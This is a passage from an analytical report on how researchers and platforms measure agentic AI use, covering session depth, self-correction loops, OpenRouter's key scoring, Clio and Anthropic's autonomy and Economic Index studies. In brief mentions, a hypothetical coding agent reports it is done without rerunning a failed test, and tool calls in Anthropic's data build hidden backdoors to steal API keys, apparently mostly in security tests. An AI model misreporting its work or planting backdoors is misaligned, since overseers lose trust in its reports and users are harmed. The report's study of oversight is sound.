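| Microsoft Deep Research (Arya and colleagues) | 13 | 9.4 | 89% |
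| GitHub Copilot's coding agent (Liu and colleagues) | 15 | 8.0 | 87% |
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | About 16 | 8.8 | 89% |

The Copilot figure of 8.0, like the Microsoft figures, is all requests divided by all turns. Liu and colleagues also give an average of 6.6. Some estimates from Requesty's finish reasons are higher than these figures and some are lower. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), a small study of Claude Code sessions recorded in the team's own lab, found a larger gap, with a median of 20 requests following a tool result for each request from a person.

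The agents resemble one another, and Microsoft's chat product differs from all of them. But it still calls tools and passes work between models, and 60% of its requests come without a new user message. Arya and colleagues therefore treat it as less agentic than the other products and don't use it as an example of plain chat. An analyst who labelled traffic agentic whenever most requests came from software would count it as agentic.

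The two Microsoft products differ much more in how many requests the software made per turn, after each user message, than in how many messages users sent. People sent about 2.6 messages per session to Deep Research and 2.3 to Enterprise Chat.

For this reason, a long session isn't proof of agentic use. Someone who writes 300 messages in a roleplay produces at least 300 requests, more than 99% of Deep Research sessions contain, but if the app is simple, each turn has only one request. The deepest 1% of Enterprise Chat sessions also had 52 requests or more, four times the median for Deep Research. A threshold on session length would classify the roleplay as agentic and miss half of a real agent's sessions.

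A short session can still be agentic. In Copilot's agent, 20.2% of turns consisted of one request and no tool calls, usually to explain or plan something. Microsoft's researchers class its Enterprise Assistant as agentic, but its median session has only one request, while a tenth have 28 or more. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) adds that some agent tasks take many steps while others build up a large context in a few, so prompt length can't be used to infer the number of steps. When the provider runs the tools itself, one request may contain a dozen steps.

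Session depth also doesn't measure how independently an agent works. The cloud agents in *AgentLogs* (2026), which work on GitHub's own servers, averaged 45.6 tool calls per session with a non-empty log. Copilot's agent in the code editor, where the developer can watch and step in, averaged 43.6.

Once requests are linked, timing roughly indicates whether a person or software started each one. In Deep Research, the median pause was 7.5 seconds within a turn and 125 seconds before a new user message. In Enterprise Chat, the figures were 4.6 and 146.5 seconds. But the two kinds of pause overlap. About 4% of tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' logs ran for more than a minute, which is long enough for a person to type a reply.

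### Self-correction loops

An agent that notices a failure and tries something else is doing more than running through a list of steps. To count this behaviour, an analyst can use a definition with four checkable parts: the model takes an action, an error or failed check comes back, the model takes a different action, and a new check follows.

The hypothetical coding agent completes only three of the steps. It edits a file, runs a test that fails, and edits the file again. It then reports that it is done without rerunning the test. A strict count would exclude this sequence, while a looser count would include it even if the second edit was wrong.

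| Part | Evidence in the text | Trace in metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool call and its arguments | A finish reason of tool call |
| Error or failed check | The tool's result, in the next request's input | Usually none, unless the client records success or failure |
| Changed action | Arguments that differ from the first attempt | Another tool call |
| New check | The test or build command, run again | Another tool call |

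Metadata can therefore show that an agent kept going, but not that it corrected anything. Copilot's logs also record whether each tool call succeeded, because they come from the developer's editor, where many of the tools run. Liu and colleagues sorted turns into six types and found that 9.1% of turns contained long runs of failures and retries, with a median of 36 requests per turn. Multiplying each type's share by its median number of requests suggests that these turns produced about 40% of all requests. Failures and retries would then be a large part of agent traffic, at least in coding.

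The 9.1% isn't a count of self-correction loops, because the logs leave out tool arguments. An agent that fixed its command looks the same as one that kept sending the same broken command. The success flag also misses some failures, since a tool that lists errors in code is marked as successful even when it finds errors. Another 19% of turns alternated between reading, editing and building or testing, and some of those probably contained corrections without a failed tool call.

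### False signs of self-correction

Automatic retries are the easiest to remove. Client software may resend a request when the connection drops or the answer takes too long, which leaves two requests in the log with the same input and no tool result between them. Matching hashes identify the pair, and identical token counts a few seconds apart are a good hint.

Polling is more common and harder to separate. An agent that has started a slow job may repeatedly check whether it has finished, and each check looks like an action that did not get the desired result. Codex's `write_stdin` tool can wait for a running command or send it an interrupt signal. It made up about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex tool calls for which Zhu and colleagues had full timings, though not all of these were waits. Two annotators for *RECEIPT* examined 108 tool calls with a timeout marker, and many turned out to be polling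 loops. In metadata, very short outputs and slowly growing inputs suggest polling, but the command itself is much better evidence.

A stuck agent repeatedly meets the first two parts of the definition but never the third. Exact repeats are easy to find in the text, but a stuck agent can also make trivial changes, such as renaming a temporary file before running the same faulty program. The analyst therefore needs a rule for how different the second attempt has to be, because otherwise the least capable agents would get the highest scores for self-correction.

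Some corrections aren't visible in the log. A reasoning model can draft a command, notice a mistake and write a better one within a single request, and Claude Code and Codex both encrypt this reasoning in their session logs. Codex does record the number of reasoning tokens, which made up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens in the sample of Zhu and colleagues. A correction made within the reasoning isn't a loop under the four-part definition, because the model received no outside result. A model that catches more of its mistakes this way will leave fewer loops in the log, so a fall in the count could come from either better models or less agentic use.

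### When a person points out the mistake

The last false sign is a correction from the user. A person's complaint and a failed test can both appear under the role "user", and either may lead to a new tool call. Real coding sessions contain many user corrections.

Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. A language model read the conversation before each prompt and labelled the prompt as a correction, a rejection, a report of a failure or none of these. The team chose that model and its instructions by testing several against labels from human experts. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these three ways on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent on another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns.

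The pushback rate was roughly the same whether the agent wrote all the code that the developer kept or none of it. A session can therefore be agentic by any count of tools and steps even if a person corrects the agent at every second message. The team also notes that when agents overwrite their own code, it is typically because the user pushed back and told them to redo it. An analyst who saw only the edits would mistake these user-requested corrections for self-correction by the agent.

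The exact rate depends on the definition and the sample. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also counts interruptions and cases where the person changes the approach because of what the agent did. The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who had installed special logging software, and they may be fussier than most. Using data from Claude Code's whole user base, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, the reverse of what Baumann and colleagues found. The two teams studied different users at different times, and neither result settles how most people supervise their agents.

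Linked sessions reduce the problem, because a person's correction normally opens a new turn and an analyst can leave out anything that happens across that boundary. This doesn't work for messages that users send while the agent is still working. Claude Code and Codex deliver those messages together with the next tool result, so only the text shows that a person wrote something, and Zhu and colleagues had to count the resulting requests as started by a tool.

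User corrections are also likely to become rarer. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that better-performing agents needed far fewer corrections. With fewer corrections, agents would work alone for longer stretches and finish jobs in fewer turns, which could raise requests per turn but lower requests per session.

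## Scoring accounts as agentic, mixed or human

A gateway that can't reliably rebuild sessions still records which API key sent each request, for billing. It can therefore assess whether a month of requests from one key, taken together, look like an agent's work. OpenRouter now calculates its agentic share this way, and by its count agentic keys sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026.

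### From seven signals to one label

In *State of AI 2026* (2026), OpenRouter scores each key from 0 to 1 based on seven weighted signals. It classifies keys that score 0.5 or higher as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

The description names four of the seven signals: the tool-call rate, the time between requests, the turns per request and the average number of "input tools", presumably the tools a request offers. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter by the company's head of data, Peter Walker, mentions tool calls, turns and timing, and adds that OpenRouter relabels every key each month. Neither source names the other three signals or gives any weights. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a commentary from late summer, notes that nobody outside the company can reproduce the labels without the weights.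 Outsiders can't derive the labels from OpenRouter's public data either, because it is a daily list of the 50 models with the most tokens, and the labels apply to keys.

In its simplest form, a weighted score is

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇*x*₇

where each *x* is a signal rescaled to run from 0 (typical of chat) to 1 (typical of an agent), and the weights *w* add up to 1. OpenRouter's formula may be more elaborate, but this one is enough to show why the weights matter. The table applies it to four invented keys, using only the four named signals. In the last two columns, one signal gets half the weight and the other three share the rest equally.

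| Key | Tool calls | Tools offered | Turns | Speed | Equal weights | Half on tool calls | Half on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.93, agentic | 0.88, agentic | 0.92, agentic |
| Chatbot with web search | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25, mixed | 0.27, mixed | 0.27, mixed |
| Long roleplay chat | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30, mixed | 0.20, human | 0.30, mixed |
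| Nightly summarising job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25, mixed | 0.17, human | 0.50, agentic |

The coding agent is labeled agentic under any weights because all its signals are high. The nightly job gets a different label in each column, and all of them are wrong. It is a batch script that sends each request as soon as it can, so its traffic is at least as fast and regular as an agent's.

A single scale from human to agentic has no place for non-agentic automation such as batch jobs. OpenRouter labels a key "human" if it shows few signs of an agent, even without evidence that a person is typing, so some of the tokens in the human class may come from scripts. In October 2026 the median gap between requests was 47 seconds for human keys, which makes it unlikely that batch jobs dominate the class. But if that is a median across keys, a few very large jobs could add many tokens without changing it.

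Timing can also make human use look agentic. If 600 people use a chat app and each sends one message a minute, the app's API key receives ten requests a second. That looks very fast unless the analyst measures the gaps within each conversation. In its description, OpenRouter does not specify which gaps it measures.

### What a score gains over a single sign

The strongest argument for a score like this is that OpenRouter can apply it to almost every key, because it needs only metadata. OpenRouter's topic classifier, by contrast, covered about 0.25% of prompts. However, OpenRouter scores only keys "with classified traffic", and Walker's charts leave out resellers, whose keys carry requests from many unrelated customers.

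Scoring a key also fixes some of the errors of judging requests one at a time, such as counting an agent's closing message as chat. If the chat and the bug fix in the two invented logs came from separate keys and the score labelled both keys correctly, the measured agentic share of tokens would be the true 97% rather than 75%.

A score is also less sensitive to software updates. When Cline switched from text to proper tool calls, its finish reasons changed at once, but its long histories and quick follow-up requests presumably didn't. A key used only for Aider, which writes its file edits as plain text, might reach the mixed class based on its number of turns and speed alone. It probably wouldn't score much higher, because two of the four named signals concern tools and Aider would get zero on both. Combining weak signals works best when they fail for different reasons, but these two tend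 to fail together because a model can only call tools included in the request.

OpenRouter reports that in October, agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for human keys. Agentic keys had a median gap of 8.5 seconds and averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for human keys. (OpenRouter appears to count every exchange with the model as a turn, including those that only return a tool result.) The company used tool calls, timing and turns to sort the keys, so the classes were bound to differ on these measures, and the differences are weaker evidence than they look.

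Request length is a better check, provided that it isn't one of the three unnamed signals. In October, the average request had 86,200 tokens for agentic keys and about 3,500 for human keys. The agentic figure is in the same range as the prompt lengths in the coding agent logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. Output and reasoning also made up a smaller share of agentic tokens in September, around 1% compared with around 12% of human tokens, according to Walker. So the score seems to separate two different kinds of traffic, at least for keys near the ends of the scale. A proper test would check the labels on keys whose use is already known, such as those of a coding tool and a companion app.

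Even a correct label describes only behaviour. OpenRouter notes that a person could be closely supervising the activity on an API key labelled agentic. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) repeats this caveat in its text but not its headline. The labels are easy to misread because "human" and "agentic" sound like two kinds of user.

### One label for a whole key

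Suppose a company uses the same key for a support chatbot and a coding agent. In one month the chatbot makes 9,000 requests and the agent makes 1,000, and each kind of request matches OpenRouter's October averages.

| | Chatbot | Coding agent | Whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests that use a tool | 1% | 80% | 8.9% |
| Tokens | 31.5 million | 86.2 million | 117.7 million |

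Agents account for 73% of this key's tokens. But if the score averages its signals over requests, the key looks mostly like a chat product, because fewer than one request in eleven includes tools. Labeling the key human would count all 117.7 million tokens as human, while labeling it mixed would still exclude them all from the agentic total.

The opposite mistake, counting chat as agentic, produces a much smaller error. A key with 9,000 agent requests and 1,000 chatbot requests would almost certainly be scored as agentic, and the chat would make up less than 0.5% of its tokens. Shared keys therefore probably lower the measured agentic share of tokens more often than they raise it. Customers who give each product its own key avoid the problem, and OpenRouter's figures would be easier to interpret if the company reported how many do.

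The mix can also change over time. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, which concerns website visits rather than model APIs, reports that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back within one session. The traffic on an API key could shift in the same way during the month that its single label covers.

Monthly relabelling also complicates the growth rates. When a developer who used to chat adopts a coding agent, their key may move from human to agentic, and their remaining chats are then counted as agentic too. The agentic class grows and the human class shrinks by more than the developer's use changed. The same happens when a key's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, even though its use has hardly changed. To separate relabelling from changes in use, OpenRouter would have to publish how many tokens came from keys that changed label and how many came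 from keys that kept it.

### The 2026 figures

Agentic keys overtook human keys on February 6, 2026, according to OpenRouter. Figures that Walker shared in August show that by August 10, agentic keys had grown about 14-fold in six months to 7.3 trillion tokens, while human keys had grown about 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. The gap has continued to widen. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), and the rest come from OpenRouter or from accounts of Walker's data.

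| Period | Agentic keys' share of all tokens | Agentic tokens for each human token |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8% | – |
| December 2025 | 19% | – |
| February 6, 2026 | – | Passes 1 |
| August 10, 2026 | – | 5.2 |
| Last week of September 2026 | – | About 7 |
| October 2026 | 76% | – |
| November 2026 | 79% | 8.3 (week of November 23) |

The exact date of the crossover deserves less weight than it has received. The August figures are seven-day averages. If the date comes from the same series, the average for February 6 covers January 31 to February 6, and six of those days use February's new labels. The change in labels, rather than a change in traffic, could then account for part of the crossover. Given how fast agentic traffic was growing, this might move the date by days or weeks, but it wouldn't change the trend.

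The new figures also bear on the claim by Aubakirova and colleagues, in OpenRouter's 2025 study, that the median request had become part of an agent-like loop. In December 2025, just after their data ended, agentic keys had 19% of tokens, and their average request was 11 times as long as a human key's. If all other requests were as short as the human ones, the agentic share of requests, *p*, was

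*p* = (0.19 ÷ 11) ÷ (0.19 ÷ 11 + 0.81) ≈ 2%

Longer requests from mixed keys would raise this slightly. By November 2026, the agentic share had reached 21% of requests and 54% of spending. These figures exclude agents on mixed or human keys, but those agents would have to make up a large part of the remaining requests to bring the total above half, and human keys hardly use tools. So by OpenRouter's later measure, the median request wasn't agentic in 2025 or a year later.

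### Two errors in the retellings

Some reports date the crossover a year too early. Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026), for example, gives February 6, 2025. OpenRouter puts it in 2026, and PPC Land (2026), summarising a newsletter from a16z, also counts the 14-fold growth from February 2026. The earlier date also conflicts with other figures. Agentic keys had only 8% of tokens in October 2025, so they can hardly have led since February. OpenRouter began recording whether requests offered tools only in September 2025, so it couldn't have calculated one of the seven signals for February of that year.

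The second error is that *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* describes the volumes of 7.3 trillion and 1.4 trillion as weekly totals, although it also calls them seven-day moving averages. A seven-day moving average is usually an amount per day, and the platform's total traffic supports that reading.

| | If the figures are daily | If the figures are weekly |
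|---|---|---|
| Agentic and human tokens together, per month | About 261 trillion | About 37 trillion |
| Agentic tokens per week at the crossover | About 3.6 trillion | About 0.5 trillion |

*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) puts the platform's total at about 250 trillion tokens a month, and around the start of September OpenRouter advertised more than 300 trillion on its home page. Both figures are close to the daily reading. SaaStr reports that OpenRouter was processing around 28 trillion tokens a week by early summer, more than three times the 8.7 trillion that the weekly reading allows for agentic and human keys together.

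The growth rates rule out the weekly reading, even if mixed keys accounted for all the rest. Dividing the token figures by their growth rates (7.3 by 14 and 1.4 by 2.8) gives about 0.5 trillion for both agentic and human traffic, which should be equal at the crossover. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and at December's share of 19%, about 1 trillion of those came from agentic keys. If 0.5 trillion were a weekly figure, agentic traffic would have halved during the two months in which it caught up with human traffic. If it is a daily figure, agentic traffic more than tripled.

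The mistake also affects other numbers. The same commentary estimates that one application, Hermes Agent, produced roughly 20% of all agentic traffic, because it used 1.5 trillion tokens in a week. The correct weekly total is about 51 trillion, so Hermes Agent's share is closer to 3%.

### Where the mixed class went

The August comparison includes only the agentic and human classes, although OpenRouter also classifies some keys as mixed. Leaving out the mixed class can change a share considerably. If a platform's traffic is 50% agentic, 30% mixed and 20% human, the agentic share rises from 50% to about 71% when mixed traffic is excluded.

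| Treatment of mixed traffic | Calculation | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a separate class | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Drop it | 50 ÷ 70 | 71% |
| Count it as agentic | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |

All three methods are reasonable, but they answer slightly different questions, so a reader needs to know which one a publisher has chosen. OpenRouter's monthly shares use the first method. Its ratios of agentic to human tokens leave out the mixed class, so converting the August figures to a percentage gives 7.3 ÷ 8.7, or 84%, which isn't comparable with the 76% for October. A reader who compared them would think the agentic share had fallen. The crossover also leaves out the mixed class, so agentic keys can pass human keys while still accounting for well under half of all tokens.

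If agentic keys used 79% of tokens in November, 8.3 times as many as human keys, then human keys used about 9.5%. That leaves roughly 11% or 12% for mixed keys and any unlabeled traffic. This estimate could easily be off by a point or two because it combines a monthly share with a one-week ratio. November's agentic share would rise from 79% to 89% if the remainder were dropped, and to about 90% if it were counted as agentic.

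Some of the mixed traffic probably comes from agents. Agentic keys produced 79% of November's tokens from 21% of requests, so their average request was about 14 times as long as the average request from other keys. If agentic requests averaged 86,200 tokens, as they did in October, the others averaged around 6,000, well above the 3,500 for human keys. Requests from mixed keys must therefore have been much longer than those from human keys, as would happen if a chatbot and an agent shared a key.

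The size of the class also depends on the thresholds OpenRouter chose. A key counts as agentic if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1, and as mixed if it scores between 0.25 and 0.5. Raising the agentic threshold to 0.6 would reclassify some agentic keys as mixed. OpenRouter's report includes a chart of how many keys had each score in October, which gives some idea of how many were close to the thresholds. But the chart counts every key equally, regardless of how many tokens it used. A chart weighted by tokens would show how much the 79% depends on the 0.5 threshold.

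## Using a language model to read and label the traffic

OpenRouter's account scores use only metadata, so they can fail to distinguish an agent from a fast script, and they can't show whether a person told the agent to try again. The text of a request often makes both clear. But nobody can read millions of conversations, and customers put private matters and business secrets in them. Anthropic therefore has its model Claude read a sample of the traffic and answer questions about each item, and publishes only the totals.

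### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built for this. A run has five main steps:

1. An analyst chooses a sample of traffic, sometimes a filtered one, such as conversations in which Claude operates a computer.
2. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the turns, while Claude writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
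3. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
4. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, then checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

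In one example from a public dataset, a user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The conversation ends up in a group titled "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". An analyst sees the group's title and size but not the user's question.

The team estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. A run on agent traffic would cost more because Claude would have to read far longer histories.

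To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, although artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones. It is much weaker evidence that Claude can judge whether a person is supervising an agent, because that often depends on things outside the text.

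Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. It combines several imperfect safeguards, and an audit of a run on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how someone might extract private information from such output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size.

These protections apply to research. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. The 2024 paper's published results exclude business and API customers, so they contain no figures for the traffic where most outside developers run their agents.

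### Questions with fixed answers

Clio's groups help analysts find uses that nobody thought to look for. To calculate a share, an analyst needs a question with a fixed set of answers and can then count how often each answer occurs.

The labels depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a model sorted each of 250,000 conversations into one of five levels of human control, from "AI handles alone" to "complete human involvement", or marked it as not applicable. Some of the definitions depend on more than what happened in the conversation. "Equal partnership" means that the human and the AI did better together than either would have done alone. A transcript doesn't show that, so the label is a guess, and a different model might choose another one.

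A narrower question, such as whether a person wrote anything after the first tool call, would reveal less about the collaboration but would be easier to answer consistently and much easier to check.

### Nearly a million tool calls

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the public API. The company couldn't link requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately, using the system prompt and the conversation up to that point.

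| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| Human involvement on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code | 87% |
| Human involvement on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler | 67% |
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
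| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% |

Every item in the sample is a tool call, so all of it counts as agent activity under Anthropic's definition. The study doesn't report how much API traffic has no tool calls, so none of these figures measures the agentic share. It does show how much agents differ from one another, which a single percentage for "agentic" traffic wouldn't show.

The figures are shares of calls rather than tasks, so tasks with more calls count for more. If coding tasks averaged 20 calls and other tasks averaged four, coding could account for half of all calls but only one task in six. For the same reason, the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks. An agent may read 19 files and then send one email that can't be taken back. If every task had 20 calls and at most one was irreversible, 0.8% of calls would mean that 16% of tasks included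 an irreversible action.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic didn't define each number and let Claude use its general judgment, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for deciding whether any one action is "autonomous".

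Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A routine health check requires few decisions, so it presumably scored high on autonomy because no person was involved.

Most groups had low risk scores, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. But a group's average score can hide a few dangerous calls among many harmless ones. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a new and risky use by two or three companies wouldn't appear at all, even though overseers would probably want to hear about it first.

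### Where the labels go wrong

Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A prompt can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as when an automated moderation system sends Claude a customer's message to assess.

Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If 73% is too high, more than 27% of calls had no person involved. (A footnote applies the upper bound to the 80% figure, but that figure also counts safeguards that don't need a person, such as limited permissions.)

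However, the upper bound holds only for human involvement that is visible in the text. Claude can't see a developer watching the screen or later review by a company's staff, so it will miss some supervision. The two errors are in opposite directions, so the true share of calls with some human oversight could be above or below 73%.

Anthropic suggests two plausible explanations for the 20-point gap between simple and complex tasks: approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The known labelling error could also contribute, because jobs like assessing one customer message are simple and contain a person's words. If Claude makes this mistake more often on simple tasks, the real gap is smaller.

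Another problem is that simulated actions can be hard to distinguish from real ones. Among Anthropic's examples, the group of calls with the highest risk score involved building hidden backdoors to steal API keys, and it scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many of these calls came from security tests. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered ever took place. Better prompts for the labelling model won't fully solve this, because realistic tests are designed to look like real use.

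The labels are difficult to check because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading customers' data. They validated the labels on internal data where possible, but labels that work well on Anthropic's own use may work less well on a bank's or a hospital's. They also let Claude answer "not inferable" or "other", which should reduce guessing. The prompts and further details are in a separate appendix. The main text gives the direction of the error on human involvement but not its size.

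Claude Code could provide a better test, because Anthropic can tell which sessions ran with full automatic approval. Researchers could show Claude a single tool call from one of these sessions, with the same context that would accompany it in API traffic, and ask whether a person was involved. They could then compare the answer with what happened in the session, and repeat the test on sessions in which users approved every action.

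Agreement between two automated systems is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts, because both systems could make the same mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were and compared its ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The correlation across groups of conversations was 0.71, so the two methods broadly agree. Baumann and colleagues used labels from human experts to choose their model, which is a more convincing check.

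Tamkin and colleagues also planned to keep updating Clio to use the latest Claude models. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but switching models can change a published share even when usage hasn't changed. Relabelling an old sample with the new model would show how much of the change came from the switch.

### Whole sessions in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic can measure how long the agent works instead of asking a model to estimate the agent's independence. The study timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

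The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, but nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so the often-repeated finding that Claude Code was working for longer concerns a very small part of its use.

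Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a different set of Claude Code data, shows a similar pattern. The median session lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. A session can include several turns, so the 94 minutes doesn't show that turns had doubled in length again.

Duration is also an imperfect measure of independence. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and parallel subagents can shorten a turn while the agent does more. Anthropic argues that because duration rose smoothly across model releases, better models are probably not the only cause, and that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks may also have contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic thinks the drop may be due to the new users and to people returning from holiday projects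 to more tightly defined work. If so, the earlier rise may also partly reflect who was using the product.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic's own figure measures how long Claude ran, rather than how long a person would need to do the same work. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would fit both figures, with no unused autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

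Anthropic's internal data support the claim better. From August to December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users were more likely to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. An approval request may leave some evidence in an agent's instructions, but a person who watches without interrupting leaves none, so some agents that look unsupervised in the API data may have an experienced user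 watching them.

Claude also classified why work stopped in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Duration alone can't separate these cases, because a turn that ends in a good question may be as long as one that a frustrated user cut short.

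The Claude Code figures on duration and interruptions cover interactive sessions, so they exclude runs that software started without a person present. They also come almost entirely from programming, where people can test the results. Anthropic later extended this approach to about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Those sessions also come from Claude Code, so they can't show how people supervise agents in customer service or finance either.

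### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude, uses another pair of labels, automation and augmentation, that readers can easily mistake for agentic and conversational. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), Claude sorts each conversation into one of five types. Directive and feedback loop count as automation. Task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation, in which the AI complements the user's abilities.

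In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* classified 77% of API use as automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Automated use was still dominant in the API in data from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, the automated share of API traffic had "decreased sharply", according to the March report, which gives the numbers in an appendix.

The March report isn't entirely consistent about this. Its opening summary says augmentation increased only "slightly" in API traffic, but if nearly every conversation is either automation or augmentation, a sharp fall in automation should produce an equally sharp rise in augmentation.

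Automation and augmentation can also be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives a request to edit an email, followed by "make it more casual", as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. But someone who refines a draft over several messages could also be iterating on a task, which counts as augmentation. A small change in how Claude separates feedback loops from task iteration could therefore noticeably change the automated share.

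The labels describe how a person divides work with Claude, so even perfect labels wouldn't measure agentic use, which is about how the model does its part. The table shows how the two can differ.

| Use | Economic Index category | Tools in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person has Claude translate a document | Automation | No |
| A person gives a coding agent one prompt to build an app | Automation | Yes |
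| A person asks questions to learn about a subject | Augmentation | No |
| A developer and a coding agent work through a bug together | Probably augmentation | Yes |

The 77% therefore doesn't measure the agentic share. A company that sends Claude thousands of documents to translate would raise the automated share without using an agent, and a developer who works closely with a coding agent could lower it.

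### One coding job, many labels

Claude Code makes the API figures even harder to interpret. According to the March report, it splits coding work into "smaller API calls, which are labeled as distinct tasks". These labels come from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. In the invented log, the developer asked for one bug fix, which took five requests. Claude might label the first as analysing code, the second as modifying software and the third as testing it.

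This affected the report's main measure of how varied API use was. Coding had grown as a share of API traffic, which should have concentrated use in a few tasks. But the ten most common tasks kept roughly the same share as before, because Claude Code's requests were spread across many task labels. A reader who counted each label as a separate job would overestimate both the number of jobs and their variety.

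Splitting a job could also affect the automation figures. Suppose a developer gives Claude Code a task that takes five requests, then corrects the result. The agent then makes 20 more requests, which all contain the correction if the software resends the full history. If Claude labels requests with a correction as task iteration and the others as directive, the session becomes five automated items and 20 augmented ones. If the developer had noticed the mistake after 20 requests and the agent had needed only five more, the numbers would be reversed.

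Corrections like this were common in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected. So as Claude Code's share of API traffic grew, the measured share of automation could have fallen even while agents did more of the work. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* also attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's main text does not link the fall to classification, and its explanation of the smaller calls concerns the variety of tasks. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require separate automation figures for Claude Code and for the rest of the API.

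### Autonomy as room for judgment

The Economic Index measures autonomy separately from automation. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) introduced autonomy as one of five dimensions that it estimates by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. The June report uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. Translation, which is Anthropic's standard example of automation, scores lowest, along with calculations and answers to questions. Apps, games and presentations score high because they involve many choices.

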